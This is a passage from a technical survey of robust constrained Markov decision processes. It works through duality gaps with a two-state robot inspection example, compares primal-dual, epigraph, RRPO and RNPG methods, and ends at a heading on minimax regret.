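Suppose the bridge on North may be down, and a robot that finds it down has to continue along Middle. A trip by North then earns 8 if the bridge is up and 10 if it is down. To give a guarantee, the planner uses the worst case of each total. The worst case for the reward is that the bridge is up, while the worst case for h2, the hypothesis that Middle is forbidden, is that it is down. With a multiplier of λ on h2, North's value in the Lagrangian is therefore 8 − λ, even though the low reward and the violation can't both happen on the same trip.

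A robust CMDP has the same structure, because it takes the worst case of the reward and of each cost separately. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, explain why the usual duality proof doesn't carry over. Let P_r be the transition model that is worst for the reward, P_h the one that is worst for hypothesis h, and μ_P the policy's occupancy measure under model P. The Lagrangian is

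Σ μ_{P_r}(s,a) r(s,a) − Σ_h λ_h [ Σ μ_{P_h}(s,a) c_h(s,a) − b_h ].

If all these models are the same, the sums combine into the value of one ordinary MDP, as they do when the dynamics are known. If the models differ, the sums contain different occupancy measures and the Lagrangian is not the value of any single MDP, so the earlier minimax argument does not apply.

Averaging fails for a related reason. Under any one transition model, the average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy, but that third policy may differ between models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* credits Arnob Ghosh with pointing out this obstacle in 2024, before anyone had an example in which it caused a duality gap.

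The obstacle causes no problem in the four-route example, because the robot chooses only once. For each state of the bridge, the expected reward and expected costs are linear in the route probabilities. The minimum of several linear functions is concave and the maximum is convex, so the planning problem is still convex. Strong duality then holds if some policy stays strictly within every budget. A duality gap can arise only if the robot faces the same choice repeatedly.

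### A counterexample with two states

The paper on rectified robust policy optimisation gives such an example, which can be illustrated with a robot. The robot earns 1 for every step at its post, s₀, and nothing at an inspection station, s₁, where somebody checks its brakes. At the post, action a₀ keeps the robot there. With action a₁, the robot tries to leave for the station, but the attempt fails with probability p. The planner knows only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. From the station the robot always returns to its post. The discount factor is 0.5, and the robot starts at its post. The expected discounted number of visits to the station has to be at least ρ, so the constraint is a minimum instead of a budget.

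Let x be the probability that the robot chooses a₁ when it is at its post, and q = 1 − p the probability that an attempt succeeds. Starting from the post, the robot earns 1 and then either stays, with probability 1 − xq, or spends one step at the station before coming back. The expected reward V₀ therefore satisfies

V₀ = 1 + 0.5(1 − xq)V₀ + 0.25xq V₀, which gives V₀ = 4/(2 + xq).

The discounted steps total 2, and the robot spends each step in one of the two states, so the expected number of visits to the station is V₁ = 2 − V₀ = 2xq/(2 + xq).

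The reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed, at q = 0.75. Visits are fewest when attempts usually fail, at q = 0.25. The two guarantees are

V₀ = 16/(8 + 3x) and y = 2x/(8 + x),

where y is the worst-case number of visits. Solving the second equation for x gives x = 8y/(2 − y). Putting this into the first gives the best reward for each level of visits:

V₀ = (2 − y)/(1 + y), for y between 0 and 2/9.

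The upper limit of 2/9 comes from choosing a₁ at every opportunity. If q were known, the same calculation would give the straight line V₀ = 2 − y. With q uncertain, the frontier is a curve that lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which produces the duality gap.

Let the requirement be ρ = 0.1. The best stationary policy (one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state) meets it exactly. It chooses a₁ with probability 8/19, or about 0.42, and earns the primal value of 1.9/1.1 = 19/11, or about 1.727.

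The dual function is

D(λ) = max over y of [ (2 − y)/(1 + y) + λ(y − 0.1) ].

The expression in brackets is convex in y, so its maximum is at an endpoint. At y = 0 it equals 2 − λ/10, and at y = 2/9 it equals 16/11 + 11λ/90. The first value decreases with λ and the second increases, so the larger is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11. The dual value is therefore 2 − 27/110 = 193/110, or about 1.755. The duality gap is 193/110 − 190/110 = 3/110, or about 0.027.

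The dual value is the height at y = 0.1 of the straight line between the two ends of the frontier. For a general requirement ρ, the gap is 3ρ(2 − 9ρ)/(11(1 + ρ)), which is zero at ρ = 0 and ρ = 2/9 and close to its largest at ρ = 0.1. If the planner knew that p was between 0.45 and 0.55, the gap at ρ = 0.1 would shrink to about 0.003. With the original range for p, a discount factor of 0.9 and a requirement of 0.9, the gap grows to 0.31, or about 4% of the primal value of 7.71.

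A similar gap occurs in problems that limit risk instead of an expected cost. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) constructs a non-convex example with a gap of (1 − α)β, for parameters α and β between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the risk measure approaches an ordinary expectation and the gap disappears. The paper attributes the gap to the nonlinearity of the risk measure. Taking the worst case over transition models is also nonlinear, and in the two-state example the gap disappears when the range for p shrinks to a point.

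### The published illustration

The values for ρ = 0.1 are not in the paper but are recalculated from its formulas. The paper misapplies these formulas in its numerical illustration, which uses the same discount factor and range for p but sets ρ = 1 and reports a gap of 21/22. No policy can meet a requirement of 1, because none can guarantee more than 2/9 of a visit. At ρ = 1, the formula for the best policy gives a probability of 8 for choosing a₁.

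The sign of the gap is also wrong. The paper defines the gap as the primal value minus the dual value, and its formulas give 1/2 and −5/11 for these at ρ = 1, which makes the gap positive. By weak duality, which holds for every constrained problem, the dual value is never below the primal value, so any nonzero gap must be negative under the paper's definition. The formulas don't apply above ρ = 2/9, where no feasible policy exists and the dual function falls without limit as λ grows.

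The theorem's claim that a robust constrained problem can have a non-zero duality gap is still true. With the sign corrected, the same two states show this for any ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9.

### One coin toss before the start

The robot can reach the dual value by randomising only once, before it starts. With probability 0.45 it chooses a₁ at every opportunity, and with probability 0.55 it never does. The worst-case expected number of visits is 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, as required. The worst-case expected reward is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 16/11 = 193/110, which is the dual value.

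With known dynamics, the coin toss would be unnecessary, because some stationary policy would have the same occupancy measure. Here the stationary policy that matches it depends on q. If q = 0.25, the robot has to choose a₁ with probability 0.421 to match the coin toss. If q = 0.75, the probability is 0.373, because runs that always use a₁ spend less time at the post when leaving is easy. The robot doesn't know q, so it can't tell which probability to use.

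This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that strong duality holds for robust constrained problems if some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. The paper uses mixture policies, in which the agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. It defines a mixture's worst-case value as the average of the worst-case values of its policies. The worst-case reward and constraint values are then linear in the drawing probabilities, so the frontier can't fall below the line between two policies.

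According to the paper with the counterexample, this changes the problem, since classical constrained MDPs allow any stationary randomised policy and have no draw at the start. That objection is fair, but it doesn't make either theorem wrong, because the theorems are about different policy classes.

The definition Zhang and colleagues use is, if anything, cautious, because it allows a different worst-case transition model for each policy in the mixture. In the real world, the model is the same whichever policy the robot draws. A mixture's true worst-case reward is therefore at least as high as the reward under their definition, and its true worst-case cost is no higher than the cost under their definition. In the two-state example, the true and defined values are equal.

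Remembering more than the result of a coin toss can help the robot further. Suppose it never uses a₁ on half its runs, and on the other half uses a₁ until it has reached the station once and then stays at its post. On the second kind of run, the discounted number of visits is q/(1 + q), which is 0.2 at q = 0.25 and 0.429 at q = 0.75. Averaged over both kinds of run, this guarantees 0.1 visits (at q = 0.25) and a reward of 2 − 0.214 = 1.786 (at q = 0.75).

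| Policy | Worst-case visits | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a₁ | 0 | 2 |
| Always use a₁ | 0.222 | 1.455 |
| Use a₁ with probability 0.421 at each step | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Coin toss between never and always | 0.1 | 1.755 |
| Coin toss between never and until the first visit | 0.1 | 1.786 |

The last policy earns more than the dual value of 1.755, which is an upper bound only for stationary policies and mixtures of them. Stopping after one visit avoids the extra trips that accumulate when leaving is easy, so the two worst cases are closer together.

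Without the constraint, the robot would not need memory or randomization. Because p affects only one state and action, the uncertainty set here is rectangular, meaning that the worst case can vary independently for each state and action. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) recall in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for such sets, some optimal policy for an unconstrained robust MDP is stationary and deterministic. For general uncertainty sets, optimal policies may have to depend on the history.

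Papers on robust MDPs also use "strong duality" to mean that the order of choosing the policy and the transition model doesn't affect the value. This property holds for convex, compact rectangular sets of transition models when there are no constraints. It doesn't rule out a Lagrangian duality gap, and the two-state example has both.

### Whether a safety constraint should allow the coin toss

The coin toss satisfies the requirement on average, but on 55% of runs the robot never has its brakes checked. Under the stationary policy, which is the same on every run, the robot at its post leaves for the station with probability 0.105 per step in the worst case. About a third of runs then have no inspection in the first ten steps, but only about 1 in 68,000 have none in the first hundred.

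Whether this matters depends on the constraint's purpose. If the station collects samples from a large fleet of robots, it should be fine for some robots to supply all of them. But most people would reject a plan that skips a brake check on more than half of all runs. On those runs, the coin flip has selected a policy that would fail the requirement on its own, and an inspector would be right to call the run a violation.

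The soft constraint is part of the difficulty, though, because it limits only the average over runs. Someone who objects to the coin toss because of what happens on individual runs should probably constrain each run, instead of keeping the limit on the expected total and banning the coin toss. Even without the coin toss, the stationary policy leaves some runs without an early inspection.

This kind of averaging doesn't affect prohibitions. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, a mixture meets the constraint only if every policy in it does. Stationary policies also have no duality gap in this case, provided that a feasible one exists and the set of transition models is compact. As the multiplier grows, any policy with a positive worst-case cost eventually scores below the best feasible policy, so the dual value falls to the best reward among policies that never break the rule.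 As with known dynamics, the multiplier may have to grow without limit. Duality failure is a problem for soft constraints, such as energy budgets or permitted rates of violation.

### What a primal-dual method does with a gap

Primal-dual methods adjust the policy to increase the Lagrangian, and they raise the multiplier while the policy violates the constraint. In the two-state example, no multiplier leads to the best stationary policy, because the Lagrangian is convex in y and its maximum is therefore at an end of the frontier. When λ is below 27/11, the best response never uses a₁ and violates the constraint. Above that value, the best response always uses a₁, which is feasible but earns only 1.455.

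Suppose the method starts with the policy that never uses a₁ and a multiplier λ of zero, and changes λ much more slowly than the policy. Because the robot makes no visits, λ rises. The policy stays the same until λ passes 3, then switches directly to always using a₁. The robot now makes more visits than it needs, so λ falls, and when it drops below about 2.01 the policy switches back. This cycle repeats forever. The method spends 55% of its time at the policy that never uses a₁, so an engineer who stops it at an arbitrary moment will get a robot that never visits the station 55% of the time. The average reward over the cycle is the dual value, 1.755, which no stationary policy can earn without breaking the constraint.

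Primal-dual methods can also oscillate when the dynamics are known, but in that case the planner can recover an optimal policy by averaging the occupancy measures. With several transition models, there is no single occupancy measure to average. The planner can still average the action probabilities, but this produces a different policy from the coin toss. Here it gives x = 0.45, which is feasible and earns 1.711. Kitamura and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues for treating the two as equivalent, since expected returns are neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities. Their objection applies to a robot that runs the averaged policy, but not to one that draws a single policy for the whole run.

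In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method on small random problems with five constraints. When the uncertainty set contained five transition models, averaging the action probabilities failed to produce a feasible policy. With a rectangular set around one nominal model, the method without averaging failed. When the dynamics were known, averaging the occupancy measures came close to the optimum, but averaging the action probabilities did not. A year later, the paper on rectified robust policy optimisation compared methods on a simulated running robot with an energy limit. A robust primal-dual method earned less reward within the limit than a method that uses no multipliers. These results show that Lagrangian methods can perform badly, but not how much a duality gap contributes, because poor tuning or a poor local optimum could have the same effect.

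*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* itself points out that a duality gap doesn't prove that every primal-dual method fails. In the cycle above, the policy passes through x = 0.42 each time it moves from one end to the other. If it moves in small steps and the program checks each policy and stores the best feasible one so far, the stored policy will end up close to the best stationary policy. But the program can't use the dual value to tell how close.

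### Conflicting gradients

Gradient methods have a second problem, which would remain even if the duality gap were zero. When the dynamics are uncertain, these methods can get stuck before finding the policy that optimizes the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers.

The two-state example has this defect. At λ = 2.6, always using a₁ gives a Lagrangian value of 1.772 and never using it gives 1.740. But as x rises from zero, the value falls until about x = 0.31 and then climbs, so a gradient method that starts below that point moves to x = 0 and stays there. If q were known, the Lagrangian would only rise or only fall as x increased, so a gradient method would not get stuck at the worse endpoint.

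Kitamura and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for problems in which the agent minimises cost. For every discount factor γ, there is a problem with only two transition models in which some policy is a strict local minimum of the Lagrangian, although another policy is better by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.7, and the highest possible total cost is 10. Every state has a positive starting probability, so unvisited states are not the cause. For some budgets, the multiplier in the theorem is also the optimal one, so the problem can occur even with the correct multiplier.

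In the example, one transition model is worst for the objective and the other is worst for the constraint. Switching from the second action to the first lowers the objective cost under one model but raises the constraint cost under the other. At the policy that always takes the second action, the two gradients add up to the same number for every action, so no small change looks like an improvement, even though always taking the first action would give a lower Lagrangian. A slight change to the example turns this stationary point into a strict local minimum, which attracts nearby policies.

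Such conflicts can also arise without multipliers. The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues gives an example with three states, two transition models and no constraints, where the agent only minimises its worst-case cost. A policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is a strict local minimum, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. The paper attributes such traps to worst-case models that require conflicting changes to the policy. The paper also undermines the remedy proposed in 2024, which was to follow one gradient at a time instead of adding them. The erratum to the 2024 paper withdraws the guarantee for that remedy but not Theorem 1.

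## Algorithms for uncertain dynamics and their limits

Researchers have mostly used gradient methods for problems with both uncertain transitions and constraints. Dynamic programming can handle only the uncertain transitions, and linear programming can handle only the constraints.

The earliest of these algorithms were primal-dual. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) uses a standard policy gradient with worst-case values in place of ordinary ones. According to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Wang, Miao and Zou objected in 2022 that this formula isn't the gradient of the worst-case return, because the worst transition model changes with the policy. The correct gradient multiplies the visits to each state by the value of each action there, with both computed under the model that is worst for the current policy.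 Wang, Miao and Zou proposed a robust primal-dual method as a remedy but assumed strong duality, which fails for the robot with the inspection station.

### Bisection on a reward target

The 2024 method of Kitamura and colleagues does without multipliers. It uses the epigraph form of the problem, which turns the objective into one more constraint, as in the search over target rewards for known dynamics. For a target reward v, let

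M(v) = min over π of max { v − J_r(π), and J_h(π) − b_h for every h },

where each total now takes its own worst case over the transition models. The target is achievable exactly when M(v) ≤ 0, so bisection finds the best guaranteed reward.

In the inspection example, the reward lies between 0 and 2 and the robot has to guarantee 0.1 visits to the station. The first four rounds are:

| Target reward | M(v) | Next target |
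|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.122 | higher |
| 1.5 | −0.068 | higher |
| 1.75 | 0.0065 | lower |
| 1.625 | −0.030 | higher |

After seven rounds, the range is 1.719 to 1.734, which contains the best stationary reward, 1.727. The Lagrangian dual gave 1.755, so the epigraph form avoids the duality gap.

An inner loop computes M(v) by taking each gradient step on the largest violation alone, which avoids adding conflicting gradients. In the inspection example, the loop can't get stuck because leaving for the station more often always worsens the reward condition and improves the visit condition. Kitamura and colleagues claimed that the loop never gets stuck in any problem where every state has a positive starting probability, and from this they claimed an error of at most ε after roughly 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations.

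### The withdrawn guarantee

An erratum in the April 2026 version withdraws both claims. The proof needed the identity

min over y in Y of max over x in X of ⟨x, y⟩ = the same expression with Y replaced by its convex hull.

For Y = {−1, 1} and X = [−1, 1], the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

In the proof, Y contains the gradients under the models that are currently worst, and X contains the possible policies. The left side is positive when each of these models, taken alone, would allow an improvement. The right side is positive only when a single change improves all of them. Minimising the larger of x and −x shows the difference. At x = 0, moving left lowers x but raises −x, and moving right does the reverse, so no move lowers the maximum. In this example x = 0 is the best point, but the same conflict can occur at a bad policy.

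The 2024 paper found that a 2023 proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik mistakenly bounded a nonnegative quantity by a nonpositive one, and offered its own argument as the correction. The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues explains why both proofs fail.

The epigraph form and the bisection are still correct, provided that another method solves the inner problem. If the inner loop fails, the bisection may underestimate the best achievable reward but not overestimate it. Any policy the loop finds with no violation shows that the target is achievable, but the loop may get stuck and miss such a policy when one exists. The bisection then permanently discards the upper half of the range, which may contain the best reward.

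On the random problems that Kitamura and colleagues used to test Lagrangian methods in 2024, the epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with low costs in every setting. It did worse in a comparison in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). On a six-state problem in which a swimmer must limit exposure to whirlpools, it never found a feasible policy.

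### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) also turns the reward into a constraint, but it raises the target as it goes instead of bisecting. It adapts an earlier method called CRPO, which improves a violated constraint if there is one and otherwise improves the reward. CRPO can oscillate around the edge of a constraint and doesn't remember the best feasible policy it has found. RRPO keeps that policy and its reward, d₀. In each round it evaluates all the worst-case totals and does one of three things:

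1. **Threshold update.** If the policy meets every constraint and earns at least d₀, all within a tolerance δ, the program stores the policy and sets d₀ to its reward.
2. **Constraint repair.** If the policy misses a constraint by more than δ, the program takes a step that improves that constraint.
3. **Objective repair.** If the constraints hold but the reward is more than δ below d₀, the program takes a step that improves the reward.

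A repair step multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s,a)/(1 − γ)) and rescales. η is the step size, and Q(s,a) is the action's worst-case value for the total being repaired. The published pseudocode, read literally, leaves the policy unchanged after a threshold update, so it would repeat that update forever if evaluation were exact. A working version presumably also takes a step towards higher reward, as CRPO does.

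The tolerance δ can weaken the safety guarantee. With δ = 0.01 in the inspection example, the program can store a policy that guarantees only 0.09 visits instead of the required 0.1 and earns 1.752, more than any feasible stationary policy. An engineer who needs the full 0.1 can set the requirement to 0.11.

After T rounds, the guarantee allows a loss of reward of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two candidate models at any state and action. In the inspection example, where an attempt to leave fails with probability 0.25 to 0.75, c is 0.5. The permitted constraint violation also includes a term of order c, which more computation doesn't remove.

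That is a serious weakness because a planner that ignores the uncertainty has an error of the same order. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and every model is within distance c of a nominal one, a wrong model changes the expected future cost by at most c/(1 − γ) at each transition, which adds up to at most γc/(1 − γ)² over a whole run. The RRPO paper acknowledges that non-robust methods should have a similar bound. The first submission left out the term in c. During public review, readers found that the proof mishandled negative values of the advantage function, which compares an action with the policy's average, and the published version corrects this.

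The paper's tests compare RRPO with ordinary CRPO. In a 4 × 6 gridworld, a short path to the target runs close to obstacles and a longer one avoids them. Moves always succeed in training but sometimes slip in testing. RRPO learns the longer path and CRPO the short one. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, a constraint penalises speeds above 0.06, and gravity rises from 0.0025 to 0.003 in the worst case. RRPO then incurs a much smaller penalty than CRPO. Since CRPO plans only for the training model, these tests show the value of planning for uncertainty, but not whether RRPO's three steps are a good way to do it. An ablation on a simulated running robot tests that a little better. There, a robust version of CRPO gave much more variable rewards than RRPO, partly because it picks its final policy at random from those it has collected.

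### A trap with two transition models

The three-state example with a local minimum of 0.505 shows how a gradient method gets trapped even without constraints. A robot moves between two junctions, s₁ and s₂, and a muddy patch that costs 1 to cross. It starts at each junction with probability 0.45 and in the mud with probability 0.1, and γ is 0.9. Under one transition model:

- action a₁ leads to s₁ from either junction;
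- action a₂ leads from s₁ into the mud, but keeps the robot at s₂ if it is already there;
- the mud leads to s₂.

The other model swaps the two junctions.

A robot that always takes a₁ incurs a cost only if it starts in the mud, so its expected cost is 0.1 under both models. With a₂, it also crosses the mud once if it starts at the wrong junction, so its expected cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505.

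Suppose a robot using a₂ tries a₁ on 1% of its visits to s₁. Under the model where a₂ leads from s₁ into the mud, this delays the crossing slightly and lowers the cost to 0.5046. Under the other model, s₁ is the junction where the robot could have stayed safely, and leaving it raises the cost to 0.577. The worst case therefore gets worse, as it does when the robot makes the same change at s₂. If the robot raises the probability of a₁ equally at both junctions, the cost climbs to 1.94 when that probability is one half and drops below 0.505 only at about 95%, which a method that takes small steps will never reach.

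*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) gives another example of such a trap, also with two transition models. The local minimum has a cost of 0, while the best policy has a cost of −1.

### Why no other method can always succeed

Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a list of transition models, although a better search method could succeed on these examples. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

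Each clause becomes one transition model, in which the robot goes from the start to a state for that clause and picks one of the clause's three variables. In the variable's state, it chooses "true" or "false". The cost is zero if the choice satisfies the clause and 1 per step forever otherwise. Several clauses can lead to the same variable, and a stationary policy has to act the same way there whichever clause the robot came from. The worst-case cost can therefore be zero only if a single assignment satisfies all the clauses.

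If no assignment satisfies the formula, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least γ³/(2(1 − γ)), because even a coin toss picks the wrong value half the time. At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 3.6, and total costs can reach 10. A fast method with a guaranteed error below 3.6 could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

The difficulty comes partly from the restriction to stationary policies. A robot that remembered which clause it came from could always choose the right value, which would make these instances trivial. But memory isn't a general solution, because storing a history-dependent policy can take space that grows exponentially with the length of the task, as Li notes.

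Li proves that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with only two transition models. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The robot's penalty is the sum of one group under one model and the sum of the other group under the other model, so the worst-case penalty is lowest when the sums match. This splitting problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so the proof does not rule out good approximations with two models.

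### Many hypotheses recreate the hard case

Rectangular transitions avoid these difficulties when there is a single cost function. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) studies policy iteration, a form of dynamic programming, for uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state and action. Given a way to evaluate a fixed policy, policy iteration finishes in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper also gives polynomial bounds for evaluating policies when the set limits either the total change or the largest change in the transition probabilities.

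The problem becomes hard again once there are many constraint hypotheses. In a second construction by Kitamura and colleagues, each clause becomes a cost function instead of a transition model. The only uncertain transition is the one from the start, which can lead to any clause's state, so the transitions are rectangular. Each clause's cost function is highest in that clause's own part of the problem. At γ = 0.9, the future cost from there is at least 9.09, compared with at most 9 from any other clause. The worst transition for each cost function is therefore the one to its own clause, and the two together act like one of the models in the earlier list.

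If every cost function has a budget of about 8.18, a feasible policy exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. If no assignment does, every policy has a cost of at least 8.55 under at least one hypothesis. Deciding whether a feasible policy exists is therefore also NP-hard.

The cautious program with uncertain dynamics has this form, with one cost function and one budget for each hypothesis in C. C usually isn't rectangular, even if the transitions are. The lawn and car-park hypotheses are an example.

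NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, and this proof needs as many hypotheses as the 3-SAT problem has clauses. It doesn't show that five hypotheses are hard. Two quick tests can also settle many cases when the transitions are rectangular:

- For each hypothesis alone, find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. If that cost exceeds the budget for any hypothesis, no robustly feasible policy exists.
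- Subtract (1 − γ)b_h from each cost c_h, so that every budget becomes zero, and take the largest result over h for each state and action. If some policy keeps the worst-case total of this pessimistic cost at or below zero, it is robustly feasible.

Each test needs only ordinary robust dynamic programming. Problems that pass the test for each hypothesis alone but fail the pessimistic test remain undecided. An example is a task that requires the robot to cross both the lawn and the car park.

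Prohibitions, which are constraints with zero budgets, are much easier to handle when transitions are rectangular. The planner can delete forbidden actions, as it does with known dynamics, along with every action that could lead under any model to a state with no permitted action left. It repeats this until nothing changes, then maximises the worst-case reward over the remaining actions. Without rectangularity, even a single prohibition can be NP-hard to obey across an arbitrary list of models, because in the construction with one transition model per clause, a cost of zero is possible only if the clauses are satisfiable.

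### When subgradient descent does work

Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which rules out bad local minima if every state has a positive starting probability:

- For every policy, only one transition model is worst.
- For every policy, one of the worst models gives every action in every state at least as high a future cost as the other worst models do.

Under either condition, the models no longer require conflicting changes. Known dynamics satisfy the unique-worst-model condition for any number of cost functions. The other condition holds for rectangular transitions with a single cost function when the worst case varies independently for each state and action. It also holds for sets in which every transition is a known mixture of a few uncertain distributions that vary independently. For sets that vary independently only by state, Kitamura and colleagues conjecture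 that subgradient descent works but have no proof.

Requiring every policy to have a unique worst model is restrictive. Li proves that if the set of models is finite and this condition holds, then the same model is worst for every policy, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. This follows because the policies form a connected set, so any path from a policy where one model is worst to a policy where another is worst must include a policy where models tie for worst.

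Penalizing the adversary for departing from a nominal model can make the worst-case model unique. With a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, the worst case multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by a factor proportional to exp(π(a|s)γV/τ), where V is the state's future cost and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot always takes an action that leads with equal probability to states with future costs of 0 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the worst case gives the state with future cost 2 a probability of 0.86 at τ = 1 and 0.54 at τ = 10. A policy whose penalized worst-case cost is within budget may still exceed the budget under a real model, by up to τ times that model's accumulated divergence from the nominal one.

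The penalty doesn't guarantee a single worst model when the planner has many hypotheses. Each hypothesis has its own worst model, so if two hypotheses tie for the largest violation under a policy, that policy can have two worst models. Minimising the largest violation tends to produce such ties, because it lowers that violation until another one matches it.

### A faster method and its assumptions

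Ganguly and colleagues remove the bisection. Their method, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises

max { J₀(π)/λ, and J_h(π) − b_h for every h },

where J₀ is the worst-case cost that the agent wants to keep low and λ is a large fixed number. While the policy violates a constraint by more than J₀/λ, the method works on that constraint, and otherwise it works on the objective.

The minimiser nearly solves the original problem. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the largest possible total cost. The best feasible policy gives the expression a value of at most J₀/λ, which can't exceed H/λ. The minimiser's objective cost is therefore no higher than that policy's, and it violates each constraint by at most H/λ. In the inspection example, where the cost is the reward lost out of 2, λ = 50 gives a policy that guarantees 0.095 visits instead of 0.1. To prevent even small violations, Ganguly and colleagues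 add a margin ξ to each constraint.

They prove that RNPG finds a feasible policy within ε of the optimum after a number of updates that grows like 1/ε². The result is compatible with the hardness proofs because of its assumptions, which are strong:

- The best policy stays below every budget by at least a known margin ξ. With known dynamics, a constraint with slack at the optimum could be deleted without changing the best reward. In the inspection example, the best policy has no slack. Ganguly and colleagues can drop this assumption, but the method then needs about 1/ε⁴ updates and may violate constraints by up to ε.
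- No model raises a transition probability above its nominal value by a factor of 1/γ or more. At γ = 0.99, a nominal probability of 0.5 has to stay below about 0.505. This excludes the 3-SAT construction with rectangular transitions at γ = 0.9, where each clause's state would need a nominal probability above 0.9.
- One policy minimises the expression from every starting state.

An example from Grand-Clément shows that this last assumption can easily fail when there are several hypotheses, even with known dynamics. In one state, a robot can take a reward of 0 or accept a bet that yields 1 under one reward hypothesis and −1 under another. If every run starts there, refusing the bet gives the best guarantee. Suppose instead that half the runs start in another state, where the best action earns 1 if the bet would lose and 0 if it would win. The bet now hedges against the hypothesis under which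 the other state earns 0, so taking it half the time guarantees an average of 0.25, while always refusing it guarantees 0.

Ganguly and colleagues fixed λ at 50 and didn't use ξ in their 2025 experiments, so the guarantee of strict feasibility doesn't cover those runs. RNPG was about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method on four small problems, and it found a feasible policy for the swimmer. These results, rather than the theorem, are the reason to think RNPG may well be the better heuristic.

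### Choosing a method

| What is uncertain | Kind of problem | Method | What the planner can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | States and actions few enough to list | Linear program over occupancy measures | Best robustly feasible policy |
| Constraints only | Neural-network policy | Gradient steps on the largest violation | Only what a check of the final policy shows |
| Constraints and rectangular transitions | Prohibitions, small enough to list | Delete unsafe actions, then robust dynamic programming | Best robustly feasible policy |
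| Constraints and slightly uncertain transitions | Budgets, small enough to list | Linear program for the nominal model with tighter budgets | Safety, with some lost reward |
| Constraints and very uncertain transitions | Budgets, small enough to list | RNPG or bisection from many starting policies | Safety if the policy passes evaluation, but not optimality |
| Constraints and transitions | Budgets, too large to list | RNPG or RRPO with approximate values | Only what a check of the final policy shows |

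When transitions are only slightly uncertain, a planner can tighten each budget by the bound γc/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the bound is 0.09, which is often small enough to accept. At c = 0.01 it is 0.9, so a planner with a budget of 1 would probably do better with a method that looks for the actual worst case.

Checking that a policy satisfies every constraint is much easier than finding one that does. With rectangular transitions, the planner evaluates the policy's worst-case cost once for each hypothesis. With a list of models, it solves one linear system for each pair of a model and a hypothesis. The planner can therefore run an unreliable search many times and keep the best policy that passes the check.

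The planner can bound how much reward a better search might add by picking any single model from the uncertainty set and solving the linear program for known dynamics. No policy can guarantee more than that optimum, because a policy's worst case is at least as bad as its result under the chosen model. In the inspection example this upper bound is 1.9, so the stationary policy that earns 1.727 is within 0.173 of the best guarantee any policy could offer, including policies with memory.

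## Minimising the largest regret instead of guarding against the worst case

In the four-route example, the cautious program sends the robot by the Long way for a reward of 3, although Middle is open with probability 0.67 and would earn 10. A common way to make a robust planner less conservative is to minimise regret, which is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy under the true constraints would have earned. But when every constraint in the credible set must hold, minimising regret usually leaves the policy unchanged.

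### Two ways to be robust

Let u_h(π) be the payoff of policy π if hypothesis h is true, and V*_h the highest payoff any policy can get under h. The regret of π under h is V*_h − u_h(π). Maximin picks the policy with the highest worst-case payoff across the hypotheses, while minimax regret picks the one with the smallest maximum regret.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) traces minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it. The paper, first presented in 2009, applies minimax regret to MDPs with imprecise rewards, where the planner knows only a set that contains the true reward function. Xu and Mannor also studied this problem in 2009.

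Maximin's supporters want a guaranteed minimum payoff, whichever hypothesis is true. They can state that minimum without working out what other policies would have earned. If a firm goes bankrupt at any payoff below 3, its owner should care about the guaranteed minimum and not about a missed chance of 10.

Regan and Boutilier argue that planning for the worst possible reward function makes policies too conservative. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, add that a low worst-case payoff may mean only that the environment is hard for every policy. Regret accounts for this by measuring how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function. Minimax regret planning picks the policy whose largest regret over the set of hypotheses is smallest. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one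 by more than δ under any hypothesis in the set.

### Why strict constraints make the criteria agree

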